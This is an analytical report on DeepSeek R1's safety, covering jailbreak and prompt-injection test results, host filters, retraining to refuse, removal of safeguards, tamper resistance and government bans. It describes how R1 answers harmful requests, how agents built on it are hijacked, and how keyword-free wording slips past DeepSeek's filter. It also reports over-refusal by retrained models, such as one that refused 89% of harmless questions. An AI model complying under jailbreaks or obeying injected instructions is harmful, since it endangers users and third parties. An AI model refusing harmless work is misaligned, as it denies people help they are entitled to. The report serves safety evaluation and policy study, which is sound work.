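This calculation helps fill a gap in Cisco's test. Cisco probably left out the copyright requests, and it did not report how R1 handled the others without a jailbreak. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 gave unsafe responses to at least half of non-copyright requests without a jailbreak. Much of the unsafe material was in the reasoning, and the minimum falls to 23% when the reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep both its reasoning and its answers harmless, but the training evidently did not work well on the reasoning.

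### DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. For each of 28 kinds of harm, its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English:

28 × 20 × 2 = 1,120.

GPT-4o graded the responses, and DeepSeek reports that these grades matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample. The company then combined the questions with its collection of jailbreak instructions and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of responses that were unsafe or outright refusals.

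| Model | Unsafe, plain | Refused, plain | Unsafe, jailbroken | Refused, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
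| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

With the filter, R1 matched o1 and Claude in safety on plain questions. DeepSeek itself rated R1 without the filter "relatively unsafe", along with GPT-4o. The difference between R1 without the filter and GPT-4o is small enough that it could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's results may also have benefited from OpenAI's filters.

DeepSeek sometimes describes R1 more favourably than its own figures justify. It says that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well, but this applies only to DeepSeek's service, which uses the filter, and not to the published weights. R1's unsafe rate on those questions was 6.6% with the filter, its lowest in any category, and 28.9% without it, the highest of any model in the comparison.

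The filter replaced some safe answers with refusals. The share of responses that engaged with a question safely fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. All of these questions were about risky subjects, so the figures don't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations, which DeepSeek did not report.

The jailbreak results are more damaging. Without the filter, R1's unsafe rate on the jailbroken questions was more than twice that of any other model. With the filter, the rate was 4.3%, lower than for plain questions. This may be because the filter first searches the user's message for keywords, and a jailbreak adds a lot of text that could contain them.

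But DeepSeek wrote both the filter and the collection of jailbreaks, so the 4.3% may be too optimistic. If a message contains none of the listed keywords, the filter never sends the conversation to the model that reviews it. An attacker who found such wording could use it repeatedly. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post on Springer Nature's community website, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all of the testing is static, while real attackers look for new attacks. The objection is fair, because DeepSeek drew its jailbreaks from a fixed collection, while Cisco's program searched for inputs that worked.

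DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, producing a set of 9,330 questions. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. DeepSeek described the unfiltered result as "a moderate level of safety standard". A model that refused every question would have scored 80%, higher than both unfiltered R1 and GPT-4o.

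### DeepSeek's advice to hosts

DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks are a more severe problem for open models when people run them locally without a filter. It advises hosts to build a filter like its own. To help them, it published the full instructions it gives V3 for reviewing conversations, but not the list of keywords. Because V3's weights are also public, a host with enough computing power could reproduce most of the system.

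The instructions contain 11 rules. An answer with illegal advice breaks them even with a disclaimer, which is stricter than DeepSeek's description of a safe answer in its own tests. Other rules ban predictions of earthquakes and stock-market crashes, advice on getting round network restrictions, and anything contrary to "local policies". A host outside China would probably want different rules, and DeepSeek notes that developers can change them. DeepSeek's advice is sensible for a business with customers, but people who want harmful answers from a private copy have no reason to follow it.

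### Why outside testers found worse results

DeepSeek's results for jailbreaks without the filter largely agree with those of outside testers. DeepSeek measured a success rate of 85.9%, compared with 74% for Zhou and colleagues and 100% for Cisco, and CAISI later measured 94% on R1-0528. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a low number, so its result is probably the best confirmation that R1 was easy to jailbreak.

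The results for plain requests differ much more. DeepSeek reported an unsafe rate of 25.2%, about half of what Zhou and colleagues found on AirBench and less than a third of what they found on cyberattack techniques. The choice of questions explains some of the gap. DeepSeek's 28 harm categories include topics such as marriage, family life, academic honesty and professional conduct, where an unsafe response may be no worse than bad advice. R1's unsafe rate was 16.9% on moral and ethical questions of this sort, compared with 32.5% on questions about physical and psychological harm, privacy and economic rights.

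The scoring was also different. A cautious but informative reply could pass DeepSeek's test and fail the stricter one that Zhou and colleagues used.

Language is another likely cause. Half of DeepSeek's questions were in Chinese, and its main table does not separate results by language, so it would not show if R1 was much less safe in English. Averaging the Chinese and English rates that Ying and colleagues found gives about 42% for R1, still well above DeepSeek's figure, and about 11% for V3, below DeepSeek's 17.6%. DeepSeek's questions were therefore not simply easier, or V3 would have done better on them too.

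The filter also matters for tests that went through DeepSeek's own service. Jiang and colleagues, who apparently used the official API, found 37% of R1's responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe, far below the rate DeepSeek measured without the filter and far above the rate with it. Either the filter was not active for API customers, it caught much less than it did in DeepSeek's test, or the prompts were weaker than DeepSeek's.

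DeepSeek's results differ most from those of outside researchers on V3. In DeepSeek's test, jailbreaks worked on R1 more than twice as often as on V3, while Zhou and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both found V3 slightly easier to jailbreak than R1. DeepSeek may have trained V3 against jailbreaks resembling those in its own collection, which would make V3 look more resistant in DeepSeek's test than in others. If DeepSeek's figures are right, they support Cisco's suspicion that something in R1's training had weakened its safeguards, though they don't show what it was.

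The supplement mostly does not address Anthropic's and CAISI's concerns. DeepSeek's test has separate categories for drugs, violence and cybercrime, but none for biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek also did not measure whether R1's harmful answers were correct, or whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent built on the model.

### Later models

The evaluation in Nature covers only R1 and V3. In its release note for R1-0528, DeepSeek promoted better benchmark scores, fewer hallucinations and support for function calling, which lets a model operate other software, but did not mention refusals. Anthropic's and CAISI's tests of R1-0528 showed little sign of improvement. Function calling also made the model more useful as an agent, but CAISI found both R1-0528 and V3.1 easy to hijack in that role.

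The evidence of a change is better for V4, which followed V3.2. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), FAR.AI found that V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request but almost none under adversarial testing. R1 had answered many plain requests unsafely even by DeepSeek's account, so the company probably strengthened its models' refusals between the two releases. Because FAR.AI tested the model through DeepSeek's API, the improvement could be in the weights, a filter, or both. For the same reason, the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for filtered R1 is probably a poor guide to how well its service resists determined attackers today.

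These results show how the models behaved, but not what DeepSeek did to make them safe. A model can refuse more requests because its developer added safety examples, changed the reward, or started from a different base model. Outsiders can tell which of these happened only if the developer describes its training.

### Commitments and Chinese law

In December 2024, before R1 came out, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised, among other things, to test their models for risks and to be more open about them. Clark's statement in September 2025 that DeepSeek had "not publicly committed to the basics of responsible model development and deployment" was therefore too strong.

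Clark had a stronger case when he wrote, more narrowly, that DeepSeek had no safety framework, meaning a published policy that would require it to test its models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. If a company makes only a general promise to test, outsiders cannot know which dangers it looks for or what result would stop a release.

DeepSeek may be doing more safety testing than it publishes. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks, those its models might pose to public safety and social stability. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, DeepSeek did not comment, and the evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. Chang and Hsiao add that the Chinese authorities' caution leads companies to keep information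 about AI risks confidential. If so, DeepSeek's silence may be due as much to that caution as to indifference. But outsiders cannot learn from the evaluation without seeing its methods or results, and it does not count as a safety framework.

Chinese law requires some safety work from companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, set rules for content and require any service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. The government standard that Ying and colleagues used for their tests covers 31 kinds of risk in five groups.

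These duties apply mainly to the public service, not to privately run copies of the weights. DeepSeek therefore had a stronger legal reason to filter its website than to train R1 to refuse, which may help explain why R1's results differ so much with and without the filter. The September 2025 warning about open models suggests that Chinese regulators had noticed this gap, but it does not require DeepSeek to change its weights.

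### What DeepSeek discloses

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company's disclosures. DeepSeek received four points on the first 15 indicators, which cover how a developer acquires and processes its training data. It earned two points for explaining the source and purpose of its synthetic data (text generated by models) and two for describing how and why it processes data. DeepSeek says it automatically removes hate speech, pornography and violence from raw data before training, a safety measure that none of the outside tests examined.

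DeepSeek scored zero on disclosing its main public datasets, its licensed sources, its web crawler and the instructions it gives the people who write or label training data. Those instructions matter for R1's refusals because they can determine what a reward model learns to treat as harmful. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether R1 answered dangerous questions because DeepSeek never trained it to refuse or because that training failed.

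The peer-reviewed paper improved this record a little. Stanford CRFM credits the Nature version with clarifying how DeepSeek used its different models to generate data, and Scientific American reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. The paper went further on safety testing than anything DeepSeek had published about R1 in January, but it came eight months after the release, when users had already downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. A safety framework would apply before the next release, but Clark's account of DeepSeek's policy dates from September 2025, so it doesn't show whether the company has adopted one since.

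## Adding safeguards to a model whose weights are public

DeepSeek could not change the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded, so the people running those copies had to add any protection themselves. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company acknowledges that anyone can also train a public model further, which "could compromise inherent safety protections".

After R1's release, other organisations tried to make it safer. Some hosts added filters, and several teams retrained the model and published the new weights. These measures can help people who want a safer model, but it is harder to stop people who want a less safe one, and the developer has to attempt that before release.

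### Filters at the hosts

A host can use an input filter to check the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter to check the model's answer before it reaches the user. Each filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a banned category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the host blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

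Microsoft used both kinds when it offered R1 on Azure, its cloud platform. It said in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that filtering was on by default and that customers could opt out. On its catalogue page for *DeepSeek-R1*, Microsoft calls the model "less aligned than other models" and warns of harmful content and low scores on jailbreak tests. It advises customers to use the filter, test their own systems and consider hiding the model's reasoning, which may be more harmful than the final answer. The university tests of R1's reasoning support the advice about hiding it.

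NVIDIA offers R1 as a trial service and refers users to DeepSeek's model card for details. Hosts may protect R1 differently, so a business should ask each one which filters are on and whether they cover the model's reasoning.

### What Azure's filter caught

PointGuard AI, which sells AI security software, tested R1 on Azure with the filter on and off. The table shows how often the model failed each test, according to the company's *Azure guardrails for DeepSeek R1*.

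| Test | Failures without filter | Failures with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic text | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| False statements | 50.4% | 0% |
| Unsafe software recommendations | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Prompt injection | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Computer viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The filter stopped most of the jailbreaks but almost none of the malware. The default filter probably checked for content such as hateful or violent language, which malicious code does not contain. Code that copies files or opens a network connection can also be legitimate, so a classifier may not be able to judge it without knowing the user's intent. Prompt injection is similarly hard to detect, because a hidden instruction to forward an email looks much like an ordinary one. A company that connects R1 to its email therefore gets much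 less protection from this filter than one that uses R1 only for chat.

The fall in false statements from 50.4% to zero is suspicious, because a content filter does not check facts. The filter may have blocked the test questions, and PointGuard AI may have counted each blocked question as a pass. If so, the filter was rejecting harmless questions, although PointGuard AI presents this result as one of the filter's best.

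PointGuard AI does not give sample sizes. The malware test must have used at least 30 prompts, since no smaller number gives 96.7%. If it used exactly 30, a single prompt would change the result by 3.3 percentage points, more than the whole improvement. The small increase in unsafe software recommendations could also be due to chance.

PointGuard AI's overall risk score is even less informative. It fell only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10, although the average of the eight failure rates fell from 49% to 32%. The company does not explain how it calculates the score. It also sells an alternative to relying on Azure's filter.

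Nor did PointGuard AI measure how often the filter blocked legitimate requests, which matters a great deal to a host because nearly all its traffic is legitimate. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so the share of blocked requests that were harmful is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

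These numbers are invented, but they show that a filter with apparently low error rates can still annoy more than ten honest users for each harmful request it stops. If a host turns its filter off for this reason, it also loses the protection against harmful requests.

### Retraining R1 to refuse

A team adds a safeguard to the model itself by training it on harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal. Enkrypt AI announced a safety-tuned distilled model on the day it published its test of R1, and other teams soon retrained more models in the R1 family.

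In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained five of the distilled models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had noticed that R1 often warned about a request and then complied, and took this as a sign that it could recognise the danger but had not learned what to do about it. So they gave R1 harmful requests along with an instruction to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and kept only the refusals. This produced 15,000 training examples, 10,000 for plain requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They did not report how many responses they discarded, so it is unclear how well the instruction would work on its own.

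The distilled models were then trained on these examples for one pass. On StrongReject, which scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1, the 32B model's score on harmful requests without a jailbreak fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Its scores under two jailbreak methods fell from 0.73 to 0.27 and from 0.61 to 0.10.

However, the retrained models also refused many harmless questions. The table gives the share of questions that each model fully refused on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming.

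| Model size | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32B | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

The retrained 7B model refused 98% of the harmful questions and 89% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them on this test. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals of harmless questions slight, which is wrong for the 32B model and even further off for the 7B model. The increase probably comes from the training data. Every request in it was harmful and every response was a refusal, so it included no questions that sound alarming but deserve an answer.

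The loss in reasoning ability was much smaller. The 32B model's average on five general benchmarks rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.3, because it gained almost eight points on the one that measures truthfulness. Its average on the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, fell by about one point.

### The full-size model

China Unicom retrained the full R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 examples (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). Some examples covered subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights, while others were ordinary reasoning problems, included to keep the models from losing their reasoning ability.

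Across the seven models, the average share of risky questions refused rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and the share of harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. (The paper's text gives the gain in refusals as 18.39 percentage points, but its table gives 8.39.) The full R1 improved more than the average, gaining 13.4 points in refusals and 20.3 points in identifying risky content. It lost 1.8 points on a set of difficult science questions. The models' programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

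R1's largest gain in identifying risky content, 72 points, was on questions about inciting separatism, so part of its improvement was political. Some of the gain may come from R1 learning to choose one of the multiple-choice options, which it had failed to do on one such question in the team's earlier test. The team wrote both the training data and the benchmark, which could make the results look better than an independent test would.

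Huawei and Zhejiang University went further in the same direction with DeepSeek-R1-Safe, released in September 2025. According to the project's page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the developers wrote training examples in Chinese and English based on laws and "core values", each with reasoning that led to a safe reply. They trained R1 on these examples and then used reinforcement learning.

Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said the new model was "nearly 100% successful" at blocking toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal acts. The success rate dropped to 40% when testers disguised the requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei gave an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than several other models, including the original R1. If those are percentage points, the original scored at least 68% on the same test.

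Huawei also reported that its model lost less than 1% in capability. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) lists benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics and counterfactual writing, but none for programming, where China Unicom's models all got slightly worse. All the scores are Huawei's own. Other researchers can test the published weights, but running them according to the developers' instructions takes at least eight of Huawei's AI servers.

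### Microsoft's version

Microsoft retrained the full R1, partly to stop it from refusing political topics. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues announced the new model, MAI-DS-R1, on Microsoft's community site. They used about 350,000 examples on topics that R1 had avoided and 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset, so about three-quarters of the data was meant to remove refusals.

MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of 3,300 questions about blocked topics in 11 languages. Hassan and colleagues say this was 2.2 times R1's rate, so R1 must have answered about 45%. (*MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's model card, mistakenly says the model "blocked" 99.3% of these questions.) R1-1776, an earlier retrained version of R1 from the search company Perplexity, answered 99.1%.

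To check that MAI-DS-R1 had not become more harmful, Microsoft ran 320 HarmBench requests and scored the reasoning and the final answers separately. Microsoft reports an average attack success rate less than half of R1's. Stricter treatment of copyright explains some of the difference. When asked for the lyrics of a well-known song, R1 supplied them, while MAI-DS-R1 declined and offered a summary.

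Copyright requests probably can't account for the whole reduction. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 had a 65% failure rate on HarmBench without a filter. If Microsoft found a similar rate, halving it would remove about 33 percentage points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for at most 25 of those points. Microsoft also reports improvements in nearly every category and prints an example in which the new model refuses to help with a romance scam.

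Microsoft reports no loss of reasoning ability and does not mention testing the model against jailbreaks. Its model card warns that the model may still produce unsafe content when someone attacks it, and advises developers to add filters and monitoring.

Huawei's and Microsoft's versions of R1 both refuse more requests for help with crime or abuse than the original, but Huawei trained its version to avoid political subjects and Microsoft trained its version to discuss them. "Safer" therefore means different things in the two announcements, and neither overall result shows how the model handles each subject.

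A safer version also helps only if people use it. Hugging Face showed 284 downloads of MAI-DS-R1 in one month, whereas users had downloaded the original R1 10.9 million times by September 2025. The 284 figure excludes customers who use Microsoft's hosted copy, but most people running R1 are not running this version.

### Safeguard removal

Microsoft and Huawei were free to retrain R1, and anyone else is free to train it to refuse less. Wallace and colleagues, who removed the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss, cite uncensored versions of two of R1's distilled models that other people had already published. Someone who wants to misuse R1 may not need to retrain it, because the original January version already answers many harmful requests and stays available after a safer one is published.

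Filters and retraining protect organizations that run the model and choose to add these safeguards, such as a bank that does not want its chat assistant to write threats. They also protect the people who use those organizations' services. The safeguards do not stop a determined attacker with a private copy of the model.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

To do more than this, a developer has to act before publishing the weights. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. If the model was never trained on the relevant papers about a pathogen, removing its safeguards exposes less dangerous knowledge, and the attacker has to supply what is missing.

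*Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims in its full title that filtering training data "Builds Tamper-Resistant Safeguards into Open-Weight LLMs". OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, after filtering out hazardous biosecurity material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse requests, then compared their performance in biology. They expected o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts, to do better, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

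These findings may not conflict. Halving the biology in a model's training data is much milder than removing a subject, since the model can learn the same fact from the remaining text. OpenAI's comparison therefore shows that a partial cut did little, but it doesn't show that a thorough one would fail.

Even if developers filter the training data thoroughly, an attacker can later train the model on the missing documents. Wallace and colleagues suggest that restoring the filtered material might have made gpt-oss more capable. A model with a web browser can also find the missing information online. Filtering can hinder legitimate users too, such as vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge.

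DeepSeek would have had to filter biology data for R1 before training DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 is built on. By the time it was working on R1's refusals, filtering would have meant repeating the most expensive stage of training. Filtering would also have done little about malware, the category in which R1 had some of its worst results, because a model learns to write malicious code largely from ordinary programming.

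### Training that resists tampering

Another approach is to make the safeguards hard to remove. While training the model, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves as little as possible. The aim is to make an attacker need so much data, time or computing power that it would be easier to use another model.

The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, but an attacker can use a different one. A claim of resistance is therefore only as good as the range of attacks simulated. The developer must also avoid blocking harmless retraining, since many people download open weights to adapt them.

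In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers would probably still need to create methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. Judging by the title of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the problem was still unsolved a year later. It would be unfair to criticise DeepSeek for releasing R1 without a tamper-proof safeguard in January 2025, because OpenAI did not claim to have one for gpt-oss seven months later.

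### Testing a misused version first

A developer that can't prevent misuse of its model can still measure how harmful that misuse could be. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss using what Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. The researchers removed the model's refusals and tried to make one copy as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

The biology results show why a refusal test isn't enough. On a set of questions about planning biological attacks, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After the extra training, the model did better than the experts.

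The training used a web browser, public and private biology questions, and laboratory protocols that another OpenAI model had added mistakes to. The resulting model did slightly better than o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three.

For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 contest problems that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, but this made little difference. The score on professional-level problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither the released version nor the trained one completed any exercise in a simulated network without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. The model's mistakes were mostly general ones, such as mismanaging its time and giving up too early on promising ideas.

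Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many while searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either area. OpenAI then published the weights. This is better evidence than a refusal score, but it still comes from one company's attempt to misuse its own model. Wallace and colleagues admit that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker could try other methods. A real attacker with better data could do more harm than the "worst case" they achieved.

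Developers can use such a test to decide whether to release a model's weights, but the test does not make the model safer. It is useful only if a bad result would stop the release. OpenAI did not have to decide whether to withhold gpt-oss, because the result was good. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

Worst-case testing is the pre-release measure DeepSeek could most easily have added for R1. It had the weights, training software and computing power, and it could have hired the biologists and hackers needed to write the questions and judge the answers. OpenAI came closest to testing a strengthened R1 when it ran its biology tests on Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently based on R1 with a web browser. But Perplexity built that commercial product to be useful, not to find out how much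 harm R1 could do.

DeepSeek could also have given R1 more of the usual safety training before releasing it in January 2025. China Unicom, which knew the model far less well, published its retrained versions in March, within about ten weeks of R1's release, and reported only small losses in reasoning.

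## What governments and platforms can do after release

R1 is now on DeepSeek's own service, the servers of commercial hosts, model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, and private machines. A government can block DeepSeek's service within days but can do almost nothing about copies on private machines. Most official measures against DeepSeek concern its app and the data the app collects, and several came before anyone had published a safety test of R1.

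### DeepSeek's app and API

On 30 January 2025, the day before Cisco and Enkrypt AI published their tests, the Italian Data Protection Authority issued an urgent order limiting how the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot could process Italian users' data (*Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator found this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and opened an investigation. The app was already unavailable in Italian app stores, but the website still worked (datenschutz notizen, *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*).

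South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. On 15 February, the app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a pause by DeepSeek while it worked with the authorities. The pause stopped only new downloads. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*, people could keep using the website or an app they had already installed, though the regulator urged them not to enter personal information.

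The Korean regulator later found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when the service launched (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Downloads resumed on 28 April. The suspension therefore changed how DeepSeek handled data but did not require the company to change how R1 answered harmful questions.

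A regulator with the right powers could use the same pressure to require that DeepSeek's filter be on and pass an independent test. The filter stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own test, so this rule could make the official service meaningfully safer for its users. The Italian and Korean authorities enforce data protection law, which is poorly suited to imposing such a rule.

### Government devices

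Bans on officials' use of DeepSeek also began before the safety tests. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency started blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The US Department of Agriculture blocked it the same day, and FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported that the department had recorded one attempt to access it by June. The Transportation Department followed on 30 January but at first had trouble blocking all of its web addresses.

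NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department banned DeepSeek, as did several states, including Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using it at the end of January, and Australia ordered it off government devices on 4 February, both citing security. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it that month over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) also lists restrictions on officials in Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands.

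In section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress banned the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High-Flyer, or China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in general (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The department can grant waivers for research and national security work, and section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems (Legis1). The law firm Freshfields notes that the restrictions also cover contractors' work for defence and intelligence agencies.

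The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. It issued the order, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, under a 2018 law on risks in the federal supply chain. Most accounts date the order to 24 July 2026, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. DHS published it only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the July date is right, that window closed about four weeks before the order was published. DHS will review the order every year.

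### Commercial hosts

The DHS order covers DeepSeek's own app as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't avoid it by renting R1 from an American cloud company. Read literally, the order even covers MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that Microsoft retrained to refuse harmful requests more often.

According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), civilian contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in the work. If they find that it was used, they have three business days to report it.

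DHS's reasons apply much more to DeepSeek's own service than to a copy of R1 on an American server. The department pointed out that DeepSeek keeps data in China, where the government has broad powers to demand it, and that officials' prompts could yield "actionable intelligence". R1 on Microsoft's servers doesn't send prompts to DeepSeek. DHS also claimed that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), and flaws in an app aren't evidence of malware in the weights.

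Of the reasons for removal reported in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the one most closely related to the safety tests is a warning that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. CAISI's hijacking results would have been a better reason to keep downloaded copies away from government email, because those copies have the same weakness. So would the finding, mentioned in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, that several Chinese models write less secure code for certain users.

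Private companies remain free to use R1. Many treat the app and the weights differently. Microsoft, for example, offered R1 to its cloud customers, although TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned* lists it among the companies that have banned DeepSeek. Chinese models have since become common in American business. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

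These figures come from a report that two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The committees want to extend the DeepSeek ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about security risks because it warns of problems that ordinary evaluations might miss, which could be true of any AI system. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a coding platform built partly on a Chinese model, may phase out such models because of "geopolitical risk", which is also not a judgement about refusals.

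The report's recommendations have no legal force. Both chairmen behind it are Republicans, and neither will be a chairman from January because Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Two earlier bills would also restrict DeepSeek. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in both houses in June 2025, a federal council would list AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies would need an exemption to use them. The defence act and the DHS order have already done much of this for DeepSeek. Senator Rick Scott's Blocking CCP Spy Tech Act of 2026 would give officials a year to investigate DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou companies. If they found a threat, the government could add the companies to a list of communications equipment and services it considers unsafe (Mangalorean's *US bill targets Chinese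 tech firms over national security concerns* (2026)). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses.

### The licence and model-sharing sites

DeepSeek has no practical way to recall R1. The MIT licence's only condition is that copies carry the copyright and licence notice, and it has no termination clause. DeepSeek could release its next model on stricter terms, but people who already have R1 would still rely on the old ones. Lawyers disagree about whether a licensor can ever withdraw a free licence, but withdrawing R1's would have little practical effect because DeepSeek doesn't know who has the files and can't switch off copies.

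The two distilled models based on Meta's Llama are a partial exception, because Llama's licence bans certain uses and requires users to delete the model if Meta ends their licence for a breach. Meta could try to enforce these terms against a company it could identify, but an anonymous attacker would ignore them.

Hugging Face could remove DeepSeek's page for R1. New users would lose the most convenient source, and software that fetches the files from that page would stop working. Existing copies would still work, and anyone who had one could upload it elsewhere. People have downloaded R1 millions of times, and a few surviving copies would be enough to make the model widely available again.

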